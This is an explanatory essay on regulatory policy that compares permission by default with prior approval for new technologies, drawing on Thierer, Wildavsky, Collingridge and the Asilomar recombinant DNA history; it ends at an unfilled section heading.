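# How Permission by Default Became the Norm for Powerful Technologies

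## What it means to need permission, and four technologies that differ

Governments control new technologies in two basic ways. Under permission by default, anyone may develop, sell or use a technology without asking first, and courts and regulators step in only if harm follows. Under prior approval, the activity is unlawful until an authority grants a license, authorization or clearance. Most inventions reach the public under permission by default, but medicines and commercial aircraft need prior approval.

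Since the 1970s, several technologies with large and uncertain effects have come under one rule or the other. Four of them differ enough to be worth comparing: recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists join from different sources), commercial satellite imaging (pictures of the Earth that private companies take from orbit and sell), social media, and genetic testing. A legislature or an agency plainly chose the rule for some of these, but for others it is harder to tell when anyone chose.

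### An app and a medicine

Suppose a programmer writes a phone app that reminds people to drink water. She can publish it the same day without approval from any public authority. An app store may check it first, but that is a private company's requirement. If the app leaks its users' data, they can sue her, and a consumer-protection agency can fine her.

A chemist with a new pill for dehydration, by contrast, cannot legally sell it until a regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has examined the evidence and approved the sale. According to the legal scholars Larouche and Yu (2025), in *Between Permission and Protection*, the evidence comes from laboratory research, animal studies and several phases of trials in people, which take many years and can cost billions of dollars.

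The programmer doesn't have to persuade an official before she starts, but contract, privacy, competition and consumer law all apply to her app from the first day. Larouche and Yu therefore consider the popular phrase "permissionless innovation" an overstatement.

### The steps in between

Few real rules sit exactly at either end. A license usually allows a person or company to do something, such as fly a plane or operate a satellite. Product approval applies to the thing itself, such as the chemist's pill. Under notification, the maker must tell an authority first and may proceed unless the authority objects within a set time. Under self-certification, the maker tests the product against a published standard and declares that it conforms, and no official checks it before sale. Many toys and household electronics enter the European market this way. After-the-fact liability relies on lawsuits,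 recalls and penalties once harm has occurred. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a post on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, lists its usual tools as injury suits, class actions, contract law, recall powers and consumer-protection rules.

The names of these steps are unreliable guides to how strict they are. US administrative law defines "license" broadly enough to include certificates, registrations, charters and even statutory exemptions, according to *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. Dozens of agencies issue tens of thousands of such permits a year. Some are what *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) calls general permits: the agency approves a whole category of activity in advance, and anyone whose project fits may go ahead with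 little or no paperwork. Others are specific permits, for which each applicant files evidence and waits for a decision. Biber and Ruhl describe activity under a general permit as "permitted until prohibited" and activity that needs a specific permit as "prohibited until permitted". A general permit can therefore work almost like having no rule, although the agency can still ask for more information or withdraw the permission.

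### Why silence in the law usually means yes

In most legal systems, a private person may do whatever the law does not forbid, while a public body may do only what the law empowers it to do. So when a new product appears that no statute covers, its maker is usually free to sell it, and regulators generally have no power to require an application first.

Larouche and Yu trace permission by default to freedom of contract and freedom of trade, and say it has been the normal condition in most countries since at least the Industrial Revolution. Prior approval is the exception. To require it, a legislature must define the products it covers, name an authority, set the criteria and tests, and attach penalties for going ahead without consent. Permission by default can take hold without a vote or a hearing, because a product went on sale before anyone had written a rule for it.

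The same thing can happen less obviously when an agency believes an existing statute covers a new product but decides to leave the product alone. This is enforcement discretion, a regulator's choice not to use a power it says it has. Makers then operate as if they needed no approval, though on paper they do. Genetic testing in the United States was in this position for decades.

### Four features of any rule

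Four questions help show what a rule does in practice: what brings a product under it, who has to prove what, what happens if the authority does not answer, and whom the rule covers.

The trigger is the feature of a product or activity that brings it under review. For medicines in the United States, the trigger is largely the intended use. An article that its maker intends to treat or prevent disease is a drug, so a dried herb can be a food or a drug depending on what the seller claims for it. A trigger can also be a technique, a level of performance or a source of funding. Whatever the trigger, companies have a reason to keep their products and activities in the category that suits them, and Larouche and Yu note that firms spend heavily on lawyers and consultants to do this.

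Dates can work as triggers too. Grandfathering means exempting what was already on the market when a new rule begins. This can be practical, since fitting pollution controls to a new factory can cost far less than rebuilding an old one. But the exemption also gives existing firms an advantage over newcomers, which they will want to keep. The economist Robert Crandall called this tendency in environmental law "New Source Bias", according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* (2017).

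The burden of proof determines whether the maker must show that a product is safe or the authority must show that it is dangerous. This matters most when there is little evidence, because the party with the burden then loses. If nobody knows whether a substance causes cancer thirty years later, it stays off the market when the maker must prove safety, but can be sold when the authority must prove danger.

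An authority's silence can count as consent or as refusal, and the choice can matter a lot. Imagine a country where makers of water-purifying tablets must file with a health office 90 days before sale. The office has enough staff to review 100 files a year, but it receives 150. Suppose that one product in ten is harmful and that reviewers catch every harmful product they examine.

If silence means yes, the 50 products that nobody examined go on sale when the 90 days run out, including about 5 harmful ones. If it means no, the forms, evidence and staff are the same, but all 50 products stay off the shelves, including about 45 that would have done people good. After three years, the country has either about 15 harmful products on sale or a queue of 150 files.

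Makers benefit from a short-staffed office when its silence counts as approval, but they want it to have money when its silence counts as refusal. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, drawing on a distinction that the lawyer Peter Huber made in 1983, observes that an industry is more likely to lobby for the budget of a "gatekeeper", an agency that controls entry to the market, than for the budget of an agency that looks for dangers in products already on sale.

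Under French administrative law, an unanswered request may be either accepted or refused by default. According to Service-Public's *Rule of silence equals agreement (SVA)*, a government information page, a request is normally accepted if the administration doesn't answer within two months of receiving a complete file. For a list of exceptions, including requests where automatic consent would endanger national security or public order, two months without an answer means refusal. The administration can still withdraw an unlawful automatic acceptance within four months.

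American law once let companies go ahead with new drugs and new industrial chemicals if the government did not object in time, but now requires them to wait for a decision. Before 1962 a company could sell a new drug 60 days after filing with the FDA if the agency did not object. Clarke's *50 Years* explains that a new drug has since needed an affirmative decision. For industrial chemicals, the older statute required a notice at least 90 days before manufacture (U.S. Code, 2011). According to Bloomberg Environment, if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised no problem in that time, it would drop the case and the company could begin. Since 2016 the EPA has had to make a determination on each new chemical before manufacture can start, as its *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act Frequent Questions* (2016) explains.

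Changes of this kind come close to a reversal, the term used in the later cases for a switch from permission by default to required prior approval, or the other way. Larouche and Yu, for example, describe how governments loosened control by almost completely abandoning prior approval in telecommunications as computer networks grew in the 1980s and 1990s.

A strict rule can apply to few people, which is easy to overlook. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, makes its guidelines for recombinant DNA work a term and condition of its grants, according to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026). A company that takes no such money can fall outside them. A newer policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA has the same gap because it covers only federally funded science; Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*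 urges Congress to extend it to everyone else. Borders limit coverage too. Buyers can sometimes get the same product or data from suppliers outside the regulator's reach, which is known as foreign availability. In those cases, a refusal at home may change who makes the sale without preventing it.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any of these rules can fail by letting through something harmful or by blocking something useful. Prior approval blocks more useful things in order to let fewer harmful ones through, and permission by default does the opposite. (Writers on regulation disagree about how to number the two errors. Larouche and Yu use "Type II" for the release of a harmful product, and critics of the FDA use "Type 1" for the same thing, so plain descriptions are safer.) Neither rule removes the error it guards against. Larouche and Yu cite an estimate, now about 25 years old, that adverse reactions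 to medicines kill some 197,000 people a year in the European Union, where all of those medicines needed authorization.

The harm from blocking a useful drug is usually harder to see than the harm from approving a dangerous one. A patient injured by a drug can be identified and may sue, but a patient who would have recovered with a drug that is not on the market seldom knows the drug exists. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a sharply critical account of the agency, argues that reviewers therefore have a personal reason to fear approving a bad drug more than refusing a good one. It also argues that mistaken refusals do not correct themselves, because they produce no complaints. It makes an exception for AIDS, where patients organized and knew which drugs they were waiting for.

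The best illustration of this incentive comes from Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". The agency still approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the application, so the episode is better evidence of the incentive than of a long delay.

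Some of the loss can't be counted the way refused applications can, because the projects never start. Larouche and Yu point to inventions of middling promise that firms never pursue because they expect testing and approval to cost too much.

That does not show that useful things blocked outnumber harmful things released. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, note that in most of the cases in the agency's historical reviews, early warnings existed and no one took preventive action. Hansen and colleagues had earlier examined 88 supposed cases of regulation against a risk that was not real, and accepted only four. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that this study had counted many highly uncertain risks as "real" by questionable criteria. Any such count also includes only the cases that somebody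 noticed and complained about, while the argument about invisible losses concerns the ones that nobody did. Some harms from things that were released are also hard to see, particularly when they build up slowly or are spread thinly across millions of people.

### The four technologies

The table gives the dates for each technology. For recombinant DNA, the starting point is the original NIH guidelines, which the Association of Public Health Laboratories' *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative* dates to 1976. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards. For social media, the dates are those of the American and European laws that shielded online services from much of the liability for what their users post. People already needed no permission to open a social network, and these laws weakened after-the-fact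 liability, the control that permission by default otherwise relies on.

| Technology | First use | Default set | Who set it | Rule today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research | 1972 (first recombinant molecules) | 1976 | NIH | Guidelines bind institutions that take NIH money; riskier experiments need a committee's prior approval; replacement proposed August 2026 |
| Commercial satellite imaging | 1999 (first high-resolution commercial satellite) | 1984, rewritten 1992 | US Congress | US operators need a license from the Department of Commerce |
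| Social media | 1997 (early social networks) | 1996 (US), 2000 (EU) | US Congress; EU legislators | No approval needed to launch; US liability shield remains; EU has added duties for platforms |
| Genetic testing | 1976 (prenatal diagnosis from DNA) | 1976 | US Congress, by giving the FDA power over medical devices; the FDA, by not applying it to laboratories' own tests | Tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself need no FDA approval; test kits sold to others generally need FDA clearance or approval |

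## The case for letting people act first and correcting harms later

In the late 1990s, anyone could start a social network without asking an official. Some people think this was the right rule and that it should apply to nearly every new technology. The best-known advocate of this view is the American policy analyst Adam Thierer. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), a book from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, he argues that inventors should generally not need officials' consent to release something new, and that anyone who wants to stop them should carry the burden of proof. Under his approach, permission is the default and liability applies after harm occurs.

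### Thierer's argument

Thierer starts from the premise that nobody knows in advance which designs will turn out safe, useful or popular, and that regulators know less than the people building them. Society finds out by trying things and learns as much from failures as from successes, so a rule that prevents failures also prevents some of the learning. This probably overstates the contrast between regulating and learning, since the staged trials that drug regulators demand are also a way of learning by trying, on a small number of people first.

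Defenders of this view also argue that restrictions cause losses nobody sees. The lost medicines described earlier are one example, and they often cite the fall in new American drugs after 1962. Thierer's main example is the internet. Until 1989 its operators barred commercial use, and a 1982 MIT handbook warned students that sending e-mail for profit over the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, was illegal. Hardly anyone could have said what the ban was preventing until it ended and online commerce took off. But the ban was milder than a licensing law, because it was only a condition for using a network that the government paid for. Private companies could run their own commercial networks, and some did.

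Thierer also argues that established firms can use approval requirements against new ones. In 2013, taxi commissions across the United States were trying to stop the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. Delay can also hurt new firms when no rival is lobbying for it. In the early 2000s, the American start-up Free World Dialup offered free voice calls over the internet. On its lawyers' advice, it asked the Federal Communications Commission to confirm that telephone regulation did not apply. The commission agreed after 18 months. By then Skype's founders, who were not American and had gone ahead without asking, had a two-year lead. Free World Dialup eventually shut down. This account comes from one of the company's lawyers, and start-ups fail for many reasons, but it shows that a company can lose time even when the regulator agrees with it.

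The last step in the argument is that liability can deal with harm after it occurs, with help from the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair or deceptive practices. Public disapproval can work too. In *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*, Thierer (2020) describes how Google withdrew its camera-equipped glasses from the consumer market within two years of their 2013 launch, after people called wearers "Glassholes", though he grants that the $1,500 price may also have contributed. Thierer wants any new law governing a technology to expire within about two years unless lawmakers renew it.

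This step looks weakest for privacy, the worry Thierer discusses most. Under the FTC's 1980 policy, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits. Emotional harm ordinarily does not make a practice unfair. Thierer's own notes quote a privacy lawyer who says most privacy class actions end in dismissal or a small settlement because the plaintiffs cannot show harm. If the harm is real but hard to prove, after-the-fact liability does little to correct it.

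### Old law for new machines

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), an article in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, argues that existing law is enough. In Dickinson's account, societies respond to a new technology with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and the legislation is usually worse than the general law they already had. Legislators write it before they understand the technology, agencies then find it hard to update, and organized interests shape it. For example, a 1901 Minnesota law required licensed elevator attendants in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson suspects that the law pleased the elevator operators' union, which soon wanted to keep unlicensed people out of the job.

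Dickinson tests the claim on artificial intelligence. Chatbots have falsely stated that an Australian mayor went to prison for bribery and that an American activist took part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Defamation law can apply even though no person wrote these statements. Liability depends on whether the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault, and has never required the defendant to have written the words. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case about a telephone company's liability for misprinting a repair shop's slogan in the phone book.

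Self-driving cars are a harder case because, after a crash, nobody may be able to say what went wrong in the software. Dickinson suggests that courts could hold makers liable without proof of fault, or presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it. In the litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, a federal court let the claims go ahead even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the software bug. Dickinson also thinks it acceptable for courts to change nothing, in which case victims who can't prove fault must rely on their own insurance. That would weaken the case for correcting harms later, since a maker has less reason to be careful if the people it injures cannot win in court.

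Dickinson concedes that new law is sometimes necessary but asks that it be "rare, modest, and general". This standard also counts against some permissive laws. Dickinson criticizes the American liability shield for online services, a special rule for one technology, as a departure from general law.

### Anticipation and resilience

Much of the theory behind this view comes from the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he wrote to *American Scientist* to defend an earlier article against the obvious objection. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), he argued that a society which allows only trials guaranteed against error can't do anything new, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

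Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety* turned this into a distinction between two strategies, anticipation and resilience. *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007), a blog's excerpt from a *Reason* magazine article, quotes the definitions. Anticipation is "control by a central mind", which tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear and to bounce back. Banning certain medical drugs is an example of anticipation, while resilience depends on things like an innovative biomedical industry.

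The argument for resilience is that anticipation requires so much knowledge. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that a government that wants to prevent a harm must know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and which remedy will work without making things worse. Resilience instead requires general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, communications and competent organizations, which help with problems nobody predicted.

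Suppose a country faces 100 hazards, all equally likely as far as anyone can tell, and five of them will happen. The government can afford to prevent ten, which on average will stop half of one of the five. If it spends the same money on hospitals, engineers and reserves that cut the damage from any hazard by a fifth, it avoids the equivalent of one whole hazard, twice as much. But if experts can narrow the list to 20 hazards that include all five, preventing ten of those stops two and a half on average, and prevention is better.

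The preference for resilience depends on how little people can foresee, so it should weaken as knowledge improves. Wildavsky did not deny this. In his 1979 letter, he wrote that leaving everything to resilience would overload a society's ability to respond, and he recommended guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils.

Wildavsky also thought that economic growth itself protects people. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite Peter Huber's estimate that a 15 percent rise in income reduces risk for a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every workplace hazard. They also note that American death rates fell from about 1,620 per 100,000 people a year at the start of the twentieth century to 840 in 2003. Some of that fall supports the opposite strategy of preventing harms in advance. Typhoid and diphtheria together killed about 59 in every 100,000 Americans a year in 1900–04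 and almost none by 1980, and much of that decline came from clean water and vaccination, which prevent disease. A defender of Wildavsky could answer that a poor country could not have paid for the waterworks.

### What the view claims about the past

People who hold this view argue that most of the feared disasters did not happen. Thierer's examples include the telephone, the camera, caller ID, radio-frequency tags and Google's e-mail service, which privacy advocates attacked in 2004 and which had 425 million users by 2012. In 2006 the US House of Representatives voted overwhelmingly, with 410 members in favor, to restrict social networks in schools and libraries because of sexual predators, but the bill died in the Senate. Thierer cites an estimate of about 115 kidnappings a year nationwide by strangers or slight acquaintances, compared with earlier claims of 50,000 or more.

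These are good examples of exaggerated fear, but nearly all of them concern communication, privacy or morals, so they tell us less about technologies that can poison or infect people. People may also have got used to some of these technologies despite being harmed by them. Users of a free e-mail service, for example, may have accepted a loss of privacy because they wanted the service. And some of the technologies that turned out well had special rules. Dickinson uses the elevator to show how fear produces foolish statutes, but early elevator laws also required safety clutches and automatic doors, so the elevator's good record is not due to general law alone.

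The other claim is that the largest internet companies are American because the United States left internet companies alone, a policy the government made official in 1997, while Europe regulated them. Thierer told a House Judiciary subcommittee that mistakes on AI would damage the country's competitiveness, and he warned against the "Europeanization" of American technology policy. But the United States also had a large single market, plentiful venture capital and a network that began as a military research project, any of which could explain much of its lead. Thierer's own Skype story doesn't fit the national pattern, since in it a European company beat an American one because the American company stopped to ask permission in its supposedly permissive home country.

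### Errors that nobody can undo

Trial and error works only if people can correct their errors in time. An escaped virus can't be recalled like a faulty toaster, and some products do their damage long before anyone notices. Manufacturers sold asbestos for decades before the scale of the deaths became clear, because the cancers it causes usually appear 20 or more years after exposure. Lawsuits eventually bankrupted major producers, but they came too late to protect the people who were already ill.

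Most defenders of this view reply that they never meant the rule to cover potential catastrophes. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that a society must anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover" where the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe. Thierer accepts precaution for extreme and direct threats to physical safety, but says they are extremely rare. In his 2022 post on Technology Liberation Front, he names autonomous weapons as a case where precaution is the right default, and adds that governments must also limit nuclear and chemical technologies.

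Wildavsky also replied that refusing a new technology can do permanent harm, because existing dangers go on killing people while safer replacements wait. *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, applies this argument to a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. It also draws on his ideas that the same objects carry both safety and danger, and that a system stays stable as a whole only if its parts can take risks.

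The second of these ideas is also the clearest account of when trial and error is safe, which is when each failure damages one part and leaves the rest able to learn. Wildavsky applied this to nuclear power, writing in 1979 that if nuclear power looked likely to dominate the energy industry, "I would want to limit it". He worried about dependence on any single energy source, whatever its accident record. By the same reasoning, trial and error is unsafe for a technology whose failure could spread to everyone, even if each use of it looks safe.

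The difficulty is deciding who must show that a technology belongs among the exceptions. Thierer (2020) wants critics to demonstrate that the harms they fear are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". The exception is wide if any one item on that list is enough. But if the harm must also be highly probable, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a catastrophe would not count, even though the objection is about such cases. Critics would also have to prove their point before anyone released the product, when there is the least evidence. And if nobody can predict how a new technology will turn out, as proponents of this view assume, it is just as hard to predict which technologies will cause irreversible harm.

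Officials can abuse the claim that a harm is irreversible. Dickinson recounts how the English Crown came to license printers and censor books before publication. The Crown argued that punishment came too late, because copies of a seditious pamphlet were already circulating by the time anyone caught its author. That was true, and it helped justify more than a century of censorship.

### Good rules and good luck

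A good outcome doesn't prove that the rule behind it was good. If ten new technologies each had an independent one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster, the chance that none of them did would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. A country that allowed all ten could therefore avoid disaster by luck, and its citizens might conclude that the fears had been silly. Lists of false alarms also tend to leave out the cases that went badly. A fair count would include the ignored early warnings that Hansen and Tickner discuss along with the fears about the camera and the telephone.

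The best answer to the objection is Wildavsky's argument that when foresight is poor, a society does better on average by keeping its resources flexible. A rule can be right on average even if some results are bad. But because the argument does not rest on individual outcomes, the list of false alarms supports it less than Thierer and Dickinson suggest. Comparing the same technology under different rules in different countries would give stronger evidence, because it would be easier to separate the effect of the rule from luck and national advantages.

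Thierer also has a reason that does not depend on results. In the *Weekend Interview* of the R Street Institute, the free-market think tank where Thierer now works, Thierer says permissionless innovation "is just about freedom". The 2014 book likewise calls freedom valuable in its own right, even when not every outcome is the best one. People who share that value could defend permission by default even after a fairly bad run of outcomes, though others will want to know how many people were hurt.

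## The case that permissive defaults arise by drift and then harden

Critics of permission by default doubt that societies can usually correct harms later. They argue that nobody chooses the permissive rule, and that by the time a product's harms are clear, so many people depend on it or earn money from it that lawmakers struggle to act. The legal scholar Edward Parson writes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (*UCLA Law Review*, about 2016) that American regulatory culture presumes research and products may go ahead unless someone firmly establishes a compelling reason to stop them. If the critics are right, the long absence of a licensing law is poor evidence that anyone judged licensing unnecessary.

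### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave this argument its best-known form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

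*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could have changed its design or the rules for its use, but nobody could have foreseen its effects on air quality or social life. Today people know the effects, but changing the car means changing roads, fuel supply and much else that they have built around it.

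Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and fix cheaply, which usually means many small units instead of a few huge ones, low fixed costs, and several rival options. He did not conclude that governments should license everything. A licensing office in 1908 would have known no more about smog than the carmakers did. His advice is close to Wildavsky's advice to keep resources flexible, but Collingridge worried more that technologies lose this flexibility as they grow unless someone deliberately preserves it.

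Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that deciding how much to buy requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, the kind of prediction Collingridge thought impossible. Croy also points out that knowledge grows gradually. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. So there may be a period when people know enough to act and can still do so without great expense. The default probably matters most in that period, because under permission by default it may be nobody's job to look for problems.

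### How a default hardens

Sunk investment can protect an existing technology even from an unbiased regulator. Suppose a company can build a plant with a cheap process for $100 million or a cleaner one for $110 million, and the cheap process will do $50 million of damage to the neighbors' health. Before construction, a rule requiring the cleaner process costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of harm. Once the cheap plant is running, the same rule costs $110 million, because the company must replace the plant. A regulator who weighs costs against benefits won't impose it, since it now costs more than the harm it prevents. This protection ends when the plant needs replacing anyway, because the cleaner process again costs only $10 million more.

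A default becomes harder to change once users have adjusted their lives to the product. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners forecast generous growth in demand, to be on the safe side, and utilities build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct even though the new power stations helped cause the growth. A government also can't easily take back a tool once thousands of hobbyists have it at home. When Parson wrote, gene-editing kits were coming onto the market for about $200.

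A product gains defenders as an industry grows around it. Parson notes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to come later and fall on the public at large, so the people who gain have more reason to organize. They may also employ the experts. After several workers who made a lead additive for gasoline died, the American manufacturer suspended sales in 1925, but it resumed them the next year when a government committee found no grounds for a ban. Robert Kehoe, a scientist who worked for the manufacturer, became the leading authority on lead in the environment, and Genus and Stirling recount that his findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. The United States did not ban leaded gasoline for road vehicles until 1996. Ignorance only partly explains the delay. Doctors had given warnings from the start, but the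 critics had the burden of proof and much of the evidence came from the industry.

Courts can treat a long period without regulation as evidence of what the law means. The FDA told Congress for decades that it had no power over ordinary cigarettes, then claimed that power in 1996. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four, relying partly on the agency's earlier denials. Long practice makes a new claim of authority harder to win in American courts, though it does not bind them.

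The same case shows how later laws can reinforce a default. Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, and the Court reasoned that Congress had written them on the understanding that the FDA could not regulate cigarettes. The Court thus treated laws that required health warnings and restricted advertising as evidence against the FDA's power to impose stronger controls. Congress gave the FDA that power in 2009.

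### The charge against the experts

Several historians and social scientists who study recombinant DNA argue that experts settled the early rules by deciding which questions counted, and so kept the decision for themselves. They mainly criticize the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, agreed on the safety precautions that became the basis of the NIH guidelines.

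In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, an essay from the 1990s, the historian Susan Wright argues that the controversy ended under pressure from governments, companies, scientists and other interests, with the technical problems unresolved. Her 1994 book *Molecular Politics* compares the United States with Britain, where the advisory committee included trade-union representatives of laboratory workers. Policy in the two countries differed between 1976 and 1978, then became similar as worries about international competition grew. The early difference supports Wright's argument, because scientists in both countries had the same evidence. The later similarity supports it less, because new safety evidence was also arriving by then.

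Before publishing the history *Genetic Alchemy* in 1982, Sheldon Krimsky served on the NIH's advisory committee and on the review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that considered whether a recombinant DNA laboratory should open there. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) lists the book among the critiques of a process that limited the discussion to technical experts and technical matters.

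Benjamin Hurlbut has made the charge most fully in recent years. *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay Hurlbut wrote with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha for *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the Asilomar scientists narrowed the question to the risks they knew best, chiefly that a dangerous organism might escape from a laboratory. The agenda excluded ethics and biosecurity. The scientists also left out the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt they could not reliably assess it. Deliberate release later became the center of the fight over genetically modified crops. *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut's 2025 essay in *Science* for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its model of scientific self-regulation. This model may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but Hurlbut says it has ended in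 "reactive distrust".

There is good evidence that the narrowing was partly deliberate. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the organizers, later recalled that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). Wider questions had already been raised. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, the bioethicist Leon Kass had called in *Science* in 1971 for political control of research. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, also notes that Matthew Meselson was missing from the guest list. Meselson was a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained that danger to the others.

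Berg defended the 1975 Asilomar meeting, arguing that it succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could address. A 2025 conference at Asilomar gives this some support. About 300 people from 25 countries, including artists, social scientists and Indigenous organizations, produced 27 documents called "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only 10 percent of participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that the scientists of 1975 had promised to restrict their own work, and the NIH could turn that promise into a rule. The entreaties were nonbinding requests for other people to act.

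That does not refute the critics, because Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut want public deliberation that returns to the original questions as experience accumulates, not a bigger conference. Some scientists have moved toward their view. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that so few people did this work in 1975 that they could, in a way, keep it under control, but that researchers should not be the only ones with a say.

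The historians' charge fits awkwardly with drift, since scientists who set out to avoid legislation were making a choice. It also concerns a field that acquired more rules than most. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local rules on recombinant DNA in Greater Boston enabled the biotechnology industry to operate there. Both the drift argument and the historians' charge claim that the wider public never decided, which can be true whether the rules are strict or loose.

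### Which risks proved manageable

Collingridge wrote mostly from the experience of the 1960s and 1970s. Parson looked at the decades since and found that Collingridge's dilemma was real but much less severe than its strongest versions imply. He sorted the risks by how well people understood them and how much power people had to control them.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
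| New technology, familiar kind of harm | Air pollution from engines and factories | Manageable | Regulators understand the pollutants and have tools that work on them |
| Rare disasters in complex systems | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Manageable | Failures are hard to predict, but operators are few and competent, and almost everyone accepts strict safety rules |
| Extreme risks from research itself | Early recombinant DNA work, particle colliders | Manageable, with doubts | Knowledge is very poor, but public funders and small expert networks have strong control |
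| Newly discovered kind of harm | Ozone loss from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | Hard | Scientists disagree at first, and industry already uses the product widely |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Effects of smartphones and social media on driving and adolescents | Hard | Effects appear late, and control means policing behavior |
| Loosely defined technology | Genetically modified organisms, artificial intelligence | Hard | One name covers very different activities, so rules are easy to aim badly or evade |

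The first kind is the strongest evidence against Collingridge. Americans cleaned up their cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. They did so because the problem became more obvious as traffic grew and engineers showed that cleaner engines were affordable. Parson adds that this pattern counts as success only if nature can recover from the damage done in the meantime.

Reactors and airliners are less of a problem for the drift view, because neither developed under permission by default. The American government has required certificates for commercial aircraft since the 1920s and licenses for commercial reactors since the 1950s. Parson contrasts the roughly 4,000 cancer deaths that researchers expected from the Chernobyl disaster with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. Coal was in use long before anyone measured those deaths,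 and nuclear power, the newer technology, was regulated more strictly.

Parson is more guarded about recombinant DNA. Research went ahead under tighter laboratory rules and no catastrophe followed, but he acknowledges that the risk assessment may have been closer to a ritual and the outcome a matter of luck. He judges the episode by whether anyone got hurt, whereas Hurlbut's complaint is about who had the right to decide, which even a perfect safety record would not answer.

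CFCs show the limits of requiring approval from the start. Manufacturers introduced them as safe refrigerants around 1930, and scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer only in 1974. A regulator in 1930 would have checked whether they were poisonous or flammable, and would almost certainly have approved them. Permission by default therefore did not cause the mistake, and could have affected only how quickly governments acted after 1974. Governments agreed to cut production in 1987.

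### What late changes leave to prove

One objection to the drift view is that permissive defaults are not always permanent. Governments have tightened many loose rules long after the products arrived, as they did with cars, cigarettes and CFCs. A critic can still say that these changes came too late for people hurt in the meantime, and that the new rules often did not apply to products already in use.

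But delay alone doesn't show that a default hardened, because lawmakers may have been waiting for evidence, or voters may have understood the harm and preferred to keep the product. Defenders of the view must show that people with a stake in the technology held up a change the available evidence already justified. They must also show that, judged by what people knew at the time, an earlier restriction would have prevented more harm than it caused by blocking useful things.

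Prior approval can harden too, because established firms and the agency that issues the licenses both have reasons to keep it. The claim that permissive defaults harden therefore needs evidence that permissive rules are harder to tighten than strict ones are to loosen. One useful measure would be the time between persuasive evidence of harm and a change in the rule. For CFCs it was at most 13 years, and industry was developing substitutes by the end of that period. For leaded gasoline it was several decades, even ignoring the warnings of the 1920s. If the delay were just as long for products that few people used or sold, hardening would not explain it.

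## The case for choosing the form of control to fit the technology

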